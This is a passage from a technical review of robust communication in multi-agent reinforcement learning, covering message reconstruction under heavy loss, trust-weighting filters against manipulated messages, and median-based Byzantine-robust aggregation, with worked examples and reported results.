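Herald, a more recent system, was originally designed for a different fault, radio links that lose most of their messages. In *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) add it to a team that has already learned to cooperate over perfect links, without changing the team's own networks. Each agent runs its own copy of Herald. Herald ignores the content of a rejected message and predicts a replacement from other evidence, whereas Xue and colleagues' reconstructor works only from the corrupted message.

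The underlying team is MAMBA, introduced in *Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Egorov and Shpilman, 2022). Each agent keeps a learned model of how its situation changes. A message contains the sender's last action and a summary of the sender's situation, made up of 32 fields with 32 possible values each. Hu and colleagues use the term *latent dynamics* for the regular way the team's summaries change over time.

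Herald has three main parts. A *tracker*, a recurrent network, keeps a running summary of all the messages so far and of how long each sender has been silent. When a message is missing, a *predictor* combines that summary with whatever arrived from other teammates at the same step. It outputs probabilities for each field and a confidence score $c$ between 0 and 1. The receiver's attention then uses

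$$\alpha_j \propto c_j \exp(\text{score}_j),$$

so a prediction with a confidence of 0.5 gets half the weight it would otherwise have had relative to the other messages. Messages that arrive and pass the checks go through unchanged.

The *verifier* decides whether to accept a message that did arrive. It first predicts the message from the history, then compares how surprising the actual message is with how surprising it expected any message to be:

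$$S = -\log_2 p(\text{received value}), \qquad H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v).$$

Suppose the history makes all 32 values of a field equally likely. Then $H$ is 5 bits, and $S$ is also 5 bits whatever arrives, so the comparison gives no reason for suspicion. Suppose instead that the history gives one value a probability of 96.9% and each of the others 0.1%. Then $H is only 0.35 bits, and if one of the unlikely values arrives, $S$ is about 10 bits. A trained classifier computes a trust score from $H$, $S$, the message and its context. The verifier then adjusts the score using the other messages from the same step, giving less weight to those with low trust scores. It rejects messages that score below 0.5, and the predictor treats them as lost.

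Hu and colleagues train the predictor to match what the agents would have received over perfect links. They train it first on recorded games with messages deleted afterward, then on games played with Herald running, because Herald's errors change what happens next. Dropping the second stage lowered the win rate on one StarCraft map by 5 points. Song and colleagues object that robust-communication methods usually add stages that take more resources to train and run. Herald sends no extra data, but every agent must run the additional networks.

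### Herald with 90% of messages lost

In the main test, each message had a 90% chance of being lost, so a typical silence lasted ten steps. Hu and colleagues played 1,000 games on each of five StarCraft maps. The table gives win rates in percent. The last column shows how much of the benefit of communication Herald preserved, calculated as its gain over playing without messages divided by the gain from receiving every message.

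| Map | All messages arrive | 90% lost, gaps ignored | 90% lost, Herald | No messages | Benefit preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 81.8 | 74.3 | 79.2 | 51.6 | 91% |
| 2s3z | 80.8 | 61.9 | 79.3 | 50.6 | 95% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 93.0 | 81.4 | 91.6 | 70.9 | 94% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 39.3 | 8.8 | 30.1 | 2.5 | 75% |
| corridor | 57.9 | 13.5 | 52.5 | 6.1 | 90% |

Hu and colleagues' headline result is that Herald kept an average of 92.1% of the ideal win rate. That average includes maps where the team wins half its games without messages, so the last column is more informative. Even that column is somewhat generous, because these agents learned to rely on messages, and a team trained without them might win more often than the no-message figures suggest.

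Repeating each sender's last message did worse than ignoring the gaps on three of the five maps. Herald also outperformed MARO, an earlier predictor from *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022). MARO kept 64.2% of the ideal win rate, but it normally trains together with the agents' policies, and here it was used with frozen ones.

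On the corridor map, versions of Herald trained at message-loss rates of 80%, 90% and 95% remained effective at rates from 60% to 97.5%, and also when losses came in bursts that made the average silence 1.43 times longer. In both tests, Herald's win rate fell much more slowly than those of the simpler methods.

### Herald with manipulated messages

Hu and colleagues then inserted false messages on the corridor map, still with 90% of honest ones missing. They used three kinds of manipulation:

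- *Flip* changes 10 to 30 of a message's 33 fields to other valid values.
- *Replay* resends the sender's own genuine message from 10 to 30 steps earlier.
- *Grad* changes up to 10 to 30 fields, choosing the values that should shift the receiver's action the most. It requires knowledge of the receiver's internal state.

Without the verifier, Grad did the most damage to a team and Replay did the least, since an old message is still partly true. The verifier restored much of the lost performance. It was trained with false messages on 10% to 50% of link-steps, but it still helped at rates up to 90%. It also helped when one to six of the six agents were hijacked, which its training had not included.

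These attack rates are demanding because only 10% of honest messages get through. At the lowest rate, half of the messages that arrive are false, and at the highest, nine in ten are.

For Herald, Hu and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each kind of manipulation and tested it on that same kind. The tests vary how often and where an attacker strikes, but they don't pit a verifier against a kind of manipulation it wasn't trained on. In real use, the kind of manipulation, and so the right verifier, won't be known in advance. No attacker was trained against the finished verifier either, and the Grad attack targets the receiver's action rather than the trust score. Retraining the attacker exposed the weakness of Xue and colleagues' filter, so Herald's results are best treated as results against fixed attackers.

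Rejecting messages could also hurt the team. When Flip changed only 10 fields, the team sometimes won more often without the verifier than with it, and more often than with no attack. The other 23 fields were still correct, and they helped a receiver missing 90% of its messages more than a prediction did. This supports an argument in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) that a receiver can't reliably judge whether to trust a message completely or ignore it, because the message contains information the receiver doesn't have. This is one reason their method weights messages by estimated reliability instead.

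### Can a receiver rebuild a message worth sending?

That point leads to a more basic objection to reconstruction. If a receiver can work out what a message would have said, it hardly needed the message, and if it needed the message, it can't work it out. Let $x$ be everything the reconstructor has to go on. When squared error is the measure, the best possible reconstruction is the average honest message given $x$, and its error is

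$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\,\lVert m - g(x)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert m - \mathbb{E}[m \mid x]\rVert^2 .$$

The remaining error comes from the part of the message that $x$ doesn't determine, which is the new information. Suppose the hiker is equally likely to be in a ravine 2 kilometres east of base or in one 2 kilometres west, and only one drone has looked. The best reconstruction of its report is 0, which wrongly places the hiker at the base. Herald outputs probabilities, so it can represent "east or west" without averaging them, but the receiver still doesn't know which ravine to fly to.

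Training agents to send informative messages can make those messages harder to reconstruct. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, rewarded agents searching a maze for sending whatever most reduced a partner's uncertainty. In mazes with long dead ends, the agents learned to transmit mostly from deep inside them, correcting teammates who expected the path to continue. When the channel shrank from 128 bits per step to 4, their success rate fell only from 73.5% to 64.4%, while that of a team that broadcast everything fell from 67.6% to 28.6%. If an attacker blocked the message from the dead end, a predictor would tend to replace it with the same mistaken expectation the message was meant to correct. A verifier might well reject the genuine message too, because it contradicts the prediction.

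The objection is weaker when successive messages share information. A receiver can largely predict a drone's current position from its position a second ago, but it needs the earlier message to do so. *QMNet* (2023), which predicts messages that agents chose not to send, gives another reason the objection is weaker. The predictor learns during training how the environment changes and how teammates behave, and the receiver's own policy may not use that knowledge without the predictor's help.

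But even a close prediction can lead to the wrong action. *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* (2020) gives an example in which a sender's scores for three actions change from (2.3, 2.8, 0.2) to (2.4, 2.7, 0.2). The change is too small for the sender to transmit, so the receiver reuses the old message, rates the first two actions at 2.8 and 2.9, and picks the second. With the new message, the first would have been best. To prevent such mistakes, the paper trains agents to prefer their chosen action by a wider margin. Herald's training penalizes both the error in the predicted message and its effect on the receiver's internal state.

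**The two-stage filter.** The filter brought the win rate back to about 55% on one of Xue and colleagues' StarCraft maps, where only one unit, the Overseer, can locate the enemy and has to tell its two teammates. This result doesn't refute the objection, although the map seems to test it directly. First, the compromised unit was chosen at random, so it may not have been the Overseer. Second, the attacker added its changes to the honest message or blended the two, and was penalized for large changes, so much of the honest content probably remained for the reconstructor to extract. If an attacker replaces the honest message with something unrelated, the reconstructor has nothing to extract and can do no better than output a typical message.

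Herald doesn't depend on traces of the honest message, but its test conditions favor prediction in other ways. It was tested on messages from MAMBA (Egorov and Shpilman), which describe the sender's situation and aren't shaped by reward. Part of the training pulls each description toward what the sender's own model predicted before its latest observation. Agents also send at every step, not just when they have something new to report. These messages are thus close to the opposite of those in the maze.

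Honest information still arrives, but late. Even with 90% losses, there is a 65% chance that at least one of a sender's ten latest messages got through. Hu and colleagues kept the 90% loss rate in the manipulation tests, so a hijacked agent's honest messages still reached its teammates one time in ten. A perfect verifier would therefore have restored the team's usual 52.5% win rate. An attacker who fully controls a drone, however, would let none of its honest messages through.

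Santos and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation. In one of their tasks, one agent knows where a landmark is and the other knows where both agents are. With messages arriving at random rates, MARO scored −29.6, while agents that used the same learning algorithm but couldn't communicate scored −114.5. But every message arrives at the first step, so the landmark's position gets through at least once. In two of their other comparisons, MARO was weaker when few messages arrived, although training it with missing messages largely fixed that. Santos and colleagues also found that sharing observations brought no benefit in several standard benchmarks, so successful reconstruction there would mean little.

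A harder test would take a sender that has information no other agent has and, from the first step, replace its messages with ones unrelated to the truth. Neither Xue and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tried this.

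## Weighting messages by estimated reliability

A receiver that can't tell whether a message is false doesn't have to choose between using it and replacing it. It can multiply the message by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, so that a doubtful report still counts for something. Take the four reports of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 10.0 kilometres again. With a weight of 0.1 on the last one and 1 on the others, the average is

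$$\frac{2.0 + 2.1 + 1.9 + 0.1 \times 10.0}{3.1} \approx 2.26$$

instead of 4.0. But a small weight doesn't limit the damage by itself. An attacker who sends 100 instead of 10 still drags the weighted average to 5.2. The weight has to shrink as the lie grows, so everything depends on how the receiver estimates it.

### Agreement between neighbors

Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, estimate the weight from how consistent the neighbors' messages are with one another. Two drones 50 metres apart should see much the same ground, while drones at opposite ends of the valley may see different things. They model this probabilistically with a *Gaussian process*, which treats what the drones see as a random function of position and uses a learned *kernel* to give the correlation between what drones see at any two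 places.

Each agent compresses its observation into a vector and sends a mean and a standard deviation for every entry. The receiver, which must also know where each sender is relative to itself, considers three explanations for each message:

- *Truth*: the sender describes its real surroundings, so its message correlates with its neighbors' messages in the expected way.
- *Plausible lie*: the message describes a scene that could exist but is unrelated to where the sender is.
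- *Implausible lie*: the message describes a scene that the model would not expect anywhere.

A hypothesis $h$ assigns one explanation to every sender. The receiver scores each hypothesis by how well it accounts for all the messages together and applies Bayes' rule. Its confidence in sender $j$ is the total probability of the hypotheses in which $j$ is truthful:

$$c_i(j) = \sum_{h \,:\, j \text{ truthful}} P(h \mid \text{messages, positions}).$$

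Suppose the receiver considers only two hypotheses, "everyone is truthful" with a prior probability of 0.9 and "drone 4 is lying" with 0.1. If the messages are 50 times as likely when drone 4 is lying, the probability that it is lying rises to $5/5.9$, or 85%, and the drone's confidence weight falls to 0.15.

The weights then enter a *graph neural network*, in which each agent adds up transformed messages from the neighbors in radio range:

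$$f_i = \sigma\Big(A z_i + \sum_j c_i(j)\, s_{ij}\, B z_j\Big).$$

Here $z_j$ is a sample from $j$'s message, $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices, $s_{ij}$ corrects for the number of neighbors, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. If every confidence is 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary network. The probability model learns only from honest observations, so this filter, unlike Xue and colleagues', needs no examples of attacks.

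### Attackers with different knowledge

In the first test, six agents each saw a small patch of a photograph and had to decide whether it showed an airplane or a car. One of the agents could be hostile. Mitchell and colleagues sorted attackers by what they know. In the table, "extra loss" is how much the attacker raises the honest agents' training loss without weighting.

| Attacker | What it knows | Extra loss | Share removed by weighting | Accuracy with weighting |
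|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Nothing, and has no goal | 4.7% | 33% | 74.6% |
| Naive | The team's networks, but not that a filter exists | 578% | 99.7% | 75.2% |
| Cautious | That some filter may exist | 61.8% | 97.5% | 73.5% |
| Omniscient | The exact filter | 34.2% | 15% | 63.5% |

With no attacker, the team reached 76.2% with weighting and 75.0% without it, so the defense did not reduce performance here. The faulty agent's messages consistently got low weights and did little harm anyway, so the low figure for that agent is not a failure of detection.

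The full filter worked better because it compared messages with one another. An attacker trained against a simpler filter, which judged each message by itself, reduced accuracy to 54.0%, barely better than guessing. The full filter removed 97.4% of the extra loss that this attacker caused under the simpler one.

The omniscient attacker evaded the filter because it trained against it, learning to mislead as much as it could while still looking honest. Mitchell and colleagues argue that no filter that leaves honest messages alone can reliably stop this, because a capable attacker can always make its messages resemble honest ones more closely. But the filter can force an attacker to do less damage in order to look honest. The omniscient attacker raised the loss by 29% with the filter running, whereas an attacker with no filter to evade raised it by 578%.

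The filter also requires an upper bound on the number of attackers. In a team of eight with the bound set to one, accuracy was 76.8% with one cautious attacker and 57.8% with two. With the bound set to three, accuracy was 70.7% with three attackers and 75.1% with one.

A second test used reinforcement learning. Six agents had to visit every free cell of a grid, and one selfish agent sent messages that left more cells for itself. By step 58, the earliest a perfect team could have finished, an honest team using the weights had covered 70.4% of the area. With the selfish agent present, a team without the weights covered only 44.5%, about the same as moving at random. Weighting raised coverage to 64.9% against an attacker trained without it, but only to 56.5% against one trained with it.

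### Evidence from a sender's actions and history

This filter uses only the messages from a single instant and doesn't check whether a sender's actions are consistent with its report. Piazza and Behzadan (2023) make this check in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*. Each agent sends its observation in readable form. The receiver feeds this observation into its own policy and compares the resulting action with the one the sender took. The receiver trusts the sender more after a match and less after a mismatch, and uses that trust to decide whose messages to use.

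On the same kind of coverage task, they compared the action check with a simpler relative of the Gaussian-process filter that rejects messages of unusual size. The two performed about equally well until the honest agents retrained with the attacker present, which changed how they wrote their messages. The size filter then began to reject honest messages and became ineffective, while the action check performed as well as before. This is a practical problem for any filter that learns what honest messages look like, because it must be retrained whenever the agents are.

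The action check works only if the receiver can see its teammates and has a copy of their policy. It also wrongly distrusted honest agents more often than it trusted the attacker. A false message passes the check if it would lead to the same action as the true one. For example, a hijacked drone flying east can report that the hiker is 2 kilometres east or 8 kilometres east, and either message will pass.

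Robots can also build trust from weaker evidence. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) gives each transmission a noisy score between 0 and 1, where a score above one half indicates an honest sender. Robots set their communication weights from the history of these scores. The method assumes the scores are independent from one step to the next, so occasional errors tend to average out. A sender whose false messages all look honest would never build up a bad record.

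### How ADMAC computes an action

Yu and colleagues designed ADMAC (Active Defense Multi-Agent Communication) to check messages against the receiver's own experience. If a message puts the hiker in a clearing that the receiver has already searched, the receiver has good reason to doubt it.

Knowing that a message is doubtful is not much use if the receiver can't turn its influence down. Most networks mix messages through many nonlinear layers, where halving one input may have almost any effect on the action. ADMAC therefore keeps each message's contribution separate until the end:

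1. The receiver updates its memory $h_i$ from its own observation $o_i$ and produces a *base preference vector*, with one number per available action.
2. It produces another preference vector for each message $m_j$, from that message and its own observation.
3. A *reliability estimator* looks at the memory, the observation and the message, and outputs a weight $w_i(m_j)$ between 0 and 1.
4. The receiver adds everything up and converts the total into probabilities with a softmax.

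In symbols,

$$v_i = f_{BP}(h_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_i(m_j)\, f_{MP}(o_i, m_j), \qquad p_i[k] = \frac{e^{v_i[k]}}{\sum_{l} e^{v_i[l]}},$$

where $f_{BP}$ and $f_{MP}$ are the networks that produce the base and message preferences, and $p_i[k]$ is the probability of action $k$. Messages never enter the memory, so a false one can't distort how the receiver interprets later messages. The downside is that the receiver also has no direct memory of an honest report once the step is over.

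Yu and colleagues prove that the weight works as a proper volume control for two of the actions. As $w_i(m_j)$ rises, the action that the message recommends most becomes more likely, and the one it recommends least becomes less likely. To see why, let $a_k$ be the preference for action $k$ from everything except this message, and $b_k$ the message's own preference. Then

$$p[k] = \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{(a_l - a_k) + w (b_l - b_k)}}.$$

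If $k$ is the action the message most supports, $b_l - b_k$ is never positive, so no term in the sum grows as $w$ rises. The sum therefore shrinks and $p[k]$ increases. For the least supported action, the signs are reversed, so $p[k]$ decreases. The result does not cover the actions in between.

### A worked example

Suppose a drone can fly east, fly west or hover. Two honest messages point east and a false one points strongly west.

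| | East | West | Hover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base preferences | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest message 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest message 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False message | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Total, all weights 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Total, weights 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

With every weight at 1, the softmax gives west a probability of 91% and east 7%. With the estimated weights, east gets 78%, west 13% and hovering 9%. The estimator doesn't need to be very accurate here, because with the honest messages' weights held at 0.9, east remains the most likely action as long as the false message's weight stays below 0.46.

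The proof leaves out in-between actions, such as hovering, because their probability doesn't always move in one direction. As the false message's weight increases from 0 to 1, the probability of hovering first rises from 8.4% to 8.8% and then falls to 1.7%.

A more serious gap is that the formula bounds the weight but not the preferences. A false message that gave west a preference of 40 would add 4 to the total even at a weight of 0.1. Message entries in ADMAC lie between −1 and 1, which limits the preferences an attacker can make a trained network output but does not give a proven bound on them.

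### Training the reliability estimator

ADMAC doesn't define a reliable message as one that nobody has changed. It defines it by its effect. Let $k^*$ be the action that the receiver would most probably choose if there were no attack. A message counts as reliable if its preference for $k^*$ is above its average preference over all $K$ actions:

$$f_{MP}(o_i, m_j)[k^*] > \frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_{MP}(o_i, m_j)[k].$$

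In the example, $k^*$ is east. Each honest message gives east a value of 1, while the others average about 0.33, so it passes. The false message gives east −1, while the others average 1, so it fails. A tampered message can pass if it still favors the right action, while an honest but unhelpful one can fail.

Training has three stages. First, the team learns to act and communicate without attacks, with all weights fixed at 1. Next, the trained team keeps playing while the simulator replaces many of the messages, some with random numbers and some with messages altered to make the best action less likely. (The replaced share is two-thirds according to the main text and half according to the appendix.) To label these messages, the simulator computes how the agents would respond to them, but the agents never carry out those decisions. This yields about 300,000 labeled examples. Finally, the estimator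 is trained as an ordinary classifier to predict the labels.

### How well ADMAC held up

Yu and colleagues tested teams of five agents on three tasks and counted the steps they took to finish. Two of the tasks were versions of FoodCollector and Predator Prey. In the third, Treasure Hunt, each agent has the location of its own treasure but can't collect it, so it has to guide the others there. Communication mattered most in Treasure Hunt and least in Predator Prey.

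Each message had a set probability of being corrupted, with no cap on how many could be false at once. The four attacks were:

- random noise added to every entry;
- the most harmful of ten random messages;
- one large step in the direction that most reduces the probability of the best action;
- five smaller steps of the same kind.

ADMAC performed best overall of the four methods tested. Random noise was the attack that least harmed TarMAC, which had no defense. Adversarial training, in which agents practice under attack, beat TarMAC under strong attacks but was slightly slower when there was no attack. The subset vote of Sun, Zheng and colleagues gave some protection but was slow even without an attack. ADMAC did not have this slowdown, and in Predator Prey it finished sooner than TarMAC even without an attack.

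A further experiment measured how much each part of ADMAC contributed when 30% of messages were under attack. Keeping the preference vectors separate, without the estimator, helped only a little. Most of the robustness came from the estimator, particularly against the attacks designed to mislead. An idealized estimator that labeled every message correctly did better still, and the real one came closer to that performance on tasks where its labels were more accurate.

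Yu and colleagues take this last result as support for their labeling rule. The support is weaker than it looks, because the perfect estimator's weights are based on whether each message actually favors the best action, so they reveal information about that action that no real estimator could have. The result is better read as an upper bound on what ADMAC could achieve.

The estimator was not trained on the attacks used in the tests, but they differed only slightly from the ones it was trained on. The one-step attack differs from a training attack mainly in how it scales the step. Yu and colleagues also don't say whether the attacks took the estimator into account when choosing a message. An attacker that did would look for misleading messages that the estimator scores as reliable, which is how the omniscient attacker got past the Gaussian-process filter.

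According to the ADMAC paper, the method becomes less robust when a message carries exclusive information, such as the lone report from the ravine, because the receiver has nothing relevant in memory to check it against. ADMAC also needs a fixed list of actions, so it can't yet output a continuous value such as a steering angle.

### Why attention is not a trust score

Attention also multiplies each message by a number between 0 and 1, but that number measures relevance rather than reliability. Das and colleagues' TarMAC learns its attention weights from task reward alone, so if every teammate sends honest messages during training, it gets no training signal for down-weighting false ones.

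The weights must also add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. A receiver whose teammates are all hijacked can ignore them only by shifting its attention to its own message. ADMAC's weights are independent, so they can all be close to 0 at once.

Heavy use of a channel shows that the team relies on it, but the channel may still be unreliable. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that 30% of the channels in a system called T2MAC carried nearly 70% of the communication. An attacker would most want to control those channels.

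*T2MAC* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) confuses confidence with trust in another way, by using "trusted" to mean that communication has low uncertainty. Each message gives the sender's amount of evidence for each of $K$ actions, $e^1, \dots, e^K$. With $S = K + \sum_k e^k$, the belief in action $k$ is $e^k/S$ and the remaining uncertainty is $K/S$. A fixed rule from evidence theory then combines the different views, and the more certain view dominates.

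Suppose the receiver has 6 units of evidence for flying east, which gives it a belief of 0.67 and an uncertainty of 0.33. A compromised sender claims 97 units for west, which gives a belief of 0.97. The rule combines these into a belief of 0.92 in west and 0.06 in east, so the sender outweighs the receiver's evidence just by claiming to be more certain.

Vehicle perception has the same weakness. In one popular system, cars share only the parts of the scene where their detectors are confident, and the ego vehicle combines them by attention. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that false data in those parts is more likely to be sent and may then get a large weight. Its defense rescales the weights using a separate trust score, based on checks of the data as a whole, its local detail, and its fit with the scene layout the ego vehicle perceives. The defense uses several checks because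 hostile cars that agree with one another can fool a single consistency test.

Herald's verifier uses other teammates' messages to judge a suspicious one. In this step, Hu and colleagues scale each teammate's attention weight by its trust score, just as they scale a predicted message's weight by its confidence. In the earlier example, a trust score of 0.05 would reduce the false signature's share of the attention from 83% to 20%.

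The verifier also fixes the length of signatures, so a sender can't gain attention by sending a large one, and it caps the size of each message's contribution. An extra 1 in the softmax denominator lets the total weight fall well below 1 when every teammate looks suspicious. These safeguards apply only to the verifier's check, and a message that passes goes to the team's ordinary attention without being scaled down.

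Attention can still be one input to a separately trained reliability score. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) rates text messages between language-model agents partly from a model's attention patterns.

### Reading trust from learned communication links

In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) looks for a similar signal in a team of agents that control traffic lights. Each agent runs one intersection and learns a *mask*, a set of probabilities of using its link to each neighbor. Murimi examines whether the masks recorded while the team runs reveal which agents have become unreliable.

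It combines how far an agent's link probabilities are from a default of 0.2 with a graph of how the agent moves from one combination of traffic situation and action to the next. An agent stuck on one signal phase, for instance, has an unusually simple graph. A standard anomaly detector then uses both kinds of evidence to rank the agents by how unusual they are.

The bad agents held one phase, inverted their queue readings, received noisy readings, or coordinated on the same phase. The main measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen bad agent ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so random guessing scores 0.5. With 10% bad agents, BARD-MARL reached an AUC of 0.843 against inverted readings on a grid of 25 intersections. On a grid of 100, it reached 0.982 against both fixed phases and coordination.

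Those are the best cases, from two different versions of the detector. Averaged over all attacks and shares of bad agents, the better version scored 0.581 on the small grid and 0.727 on the large one. Murimi also gave the detector the share of bad agents. Even with this information, about two of the ten agents it flagged in the 0.982 cases were honest.

The masks alone did poorly, averaging 0.467 on the small grid and 0.340 on the large one. A score below 0.5 means honest agents tend to look more suspicious than bad ones. Reversing the ranking doesn't fix this, because the direction changes with the conditions. Against inverted readings, the masks scored 0.719 on the small grid and 0.331 on the large one. Most of the useful signal came from the agents' behavior, which alone scored 0.701 on the large grid.

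BARD-MARL is a diagnostic tool that doesn't repair or discount messages while the team is acting. Murimi tried cutting the links to flagged agents and rerunning the traffic, but the results missed the success criteria set in advance. In one test with noisy readings, cutting the links made traffic significantly worse.

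## Combining messages with medians and trimmed means

A receiver can also limit the damage without deciding which senders are corrupted, by replacing the average of the messages with a statistic that a few extreme values can't move far, such as the median or a trimmed mean. This requires no trained detector or examples of attacks, only an upper bound $C$ on the number of attackers.

### Seven reports, two of them false

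Suppose seven drones report how far east the hiker is. The five honest reports are 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3 kilometres, which average 2.0, and an attacker writes the other two. The receiver could use any of three rules:

- The *mean* is the plain average that CommNet uses.
- The *median* is a value with at least half the reports at or below it and at least half at or above it. With seven reports, it is the fourth in order. With an even number, any value between the middle two qualifies, so the receiver needs a convention, such as taking the lower one.
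- The *trimmed mean* drops equally many reports from each end and averages the rest.

| Rule | Result if both false reports are 10 | Result if both are 1,000 | False reports tolerated out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.29 | 287.14 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped from each end | 3.66 | 201.66 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped from each end | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2 |
| Median | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3 |

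The *breakdown point* of a rule is the smallest share of false reports that lets an attacker move the result as far as they like. With a mean, one false report is enough. A trimmed mean prevents this as long as the false reports don't outnumber those dropped from each end, and a median prevents it as long as fewer than half the reports are false.

A median depends on the rank order of the reports, not the distances between them, as *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026) explains. An attacker therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. Two false reports of 2.3 look honest and shift the median and the second trimmed mean just as far as two reports of 1,000 do.

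When the share of false reports is below the breakdown point, the result is guaranteed only to lie within the range of the honest reports, which may be wide. Suppose three honest drones favor a ravine 2 kilometres east and two favor one 2 kilometres west. The median is 2 kilometres east. Adding two false reports for the western ravine moves the median to 2 kilometres west, although five of the seven reports are honest.

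The median is also somewhat less accurate than the mean when nobody is attacking. If the errors in the reports follow a bell curve, the median needs roughly 57% more reports to be equally precise.

### Medians of vectors

Most messages contain several numbers. The simplest way to extend the median to them is the *coordinate-wise median*, which takes the median of all the first entries, then of all the second entries, and so on. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes this rule and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean as fast and effective for short vectors, but not optimal for long ones.

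The coordinate-wise median can go wrong even when every message is honest. For example, if three honest messages are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), each coordinate contains two zeros and a one, so the median is (0,0,0). No weighted average of the messages equals that vector, because the entries of any such average add up to 1. If each message gives the probabilities that the hiker is in ravine A, B or C, the median assigns zero probability to all three ravines.

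The *geometric median* treats each message as a single point and picks the point $g$ with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$g = \arg\min_{y} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert y - m_j \rVert .$$

For the three messages above, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is a valid set of probabilities.

The geometric median also tolerates any number $C$ of false messages below half. Suppose $g$ lies a distance $D$ from the mean of the honest messages. Compared with that mean, $g$ can be closer to each false message by at most $D$. It must also be farther from each honest message by at least $D$ minus twice that message's own distance from the mean. Since $g$ has the smallest total distance, the gains must at least match the losses, which gives

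$$D \le \frac{2(n-C)}{n-2C} \times (\text{average distance of the honest messages from their mean}).$$

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a bound of this form. The factor is 3.3 when two of seven messages are false and 8 when three are. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) proves a bound for the coordinate-wise median that is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, so with 64 entries it is eight times as large.

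Neither median has to stay among the mixtures of the honest messages, though. Vaidya and Garg worked out how many agents that stronger guarantee takes. In *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013), all honest agents must agree on one vector that is a mixture of the honest inputs. When messages arrive on a known schedule, this requires at least

$$\max(3C+1,\ (d+1)C+1)$$

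agents. The second term comes from the receiver's ignorance of who is lying. Add the message (0,0,0) to the three above and suppose one of the four may be false. A safe answer has to be a mixture of the remaining three whichever message the receiver leaves out. Leaving out (1,0,0) forces the first entry to be 0, and leaving out the next two forces the other entries to be 0. But leaving out (0,0,0) rules out that very answer, so no safe answer exists. Three-number messages therefore need five agents to withstand one attacker, and 64-number messages need 66. *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus* (2016) responds to this growth by weakening the requirement, for instance by allowing answers within a set distance of the honest mixtures.

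### Learned messages and honest outliers

The coordinate-wise median depends on the direction of the axes. Suppose three honest drones place the hiker on an east–west road, one at its midpoint, one 1 kilometre east of it and one 1 kilometre west. Two false reports both place the hiker 1 kilometre north of the midpoint. The coordinate-wise median is the midpoint if the axes point east and north, but the false location if they point northeast and northwest. The geometric median is 0.58 kilometres north of the midpoint in both cases.

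Unlike a map, a learned message vector has no natural axes. Receivers' networks commonly begin by multiplying the message by a matrix, so training could often have produced a rotated version of the same code that worked equally well. The coordinate-wise median would then give a different answer for the same reports. The median may also be unlike any input the receiver saw in training. CommNet's receivers learn from averages, so they have seen mixtures of messages, but (0,0,0) in the example above isn't a mixture. Sun and colleagues instead take their median over actions, where each coordinate has a meaning.

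Robust averages also suppress reports from honest agents that see something the others don't. Suppose one entry of each message is 1 if the sender has seen the hiker and 0 otherwise. Seven drones send 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.14, so the receiver can still infer that something is there. The median and both trimmed means are 0, because these rules are designed to discard outliers, even when the outlier is information that only one drone has.

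This failure can happen without an attacker. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) studies computers that train one model together, each sending updates based on its own data. It proves that three robust rules fail on some simple problems that ordinary averaging solves, even if every computer is honest and no matter how many take part. The rules are the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum, which picks a single received vector close to most of the others. In the paper's example with skewed data, these rules always chose updates for two classes of data, so the model never learned the other classes.

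The formula for $D$ shows the same weakness, since the bound grows with the honest messages' distance from their own mean. The guarantee is therefore looser for a team of drones that has sensibly spread out than for one whose drones all survey the same ground.

### Trimming among neighbors during training

In some teams, the agents exchange learned values while they are still training, and a false value then affects what the receiver learns as well as its next action. Robust averages have been studied closely in one such method, *QD-learning*. Every agent sees the state of the environment and the action taken, but only its own private cost. The team wants the policy with the lowest average cost. Each agent keeps a *Q-value* for every state and action, which estimates the long-run cost of taking that action there. After each step, agent $i$ updates the Q-value for the state and action just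 tried:

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \beta \sum_{j} (Q_j - Q_i) + \alpha\big(c_i + \gamma \min_{v} Q_i(x', v) - Q_i\big).$$

The $\beta$ term pulls the agent's values toward its neighbors' values. The $\alpha$ term is ordinary learning from the agent's own cost $c_i$ and the next state $x'$.

To resist false values, each agent drops the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest values from its neighbors before updating, where $F$ is the maximum number of those values that may be false. Any false value that remains has an honest value at or above it and another at or below it.

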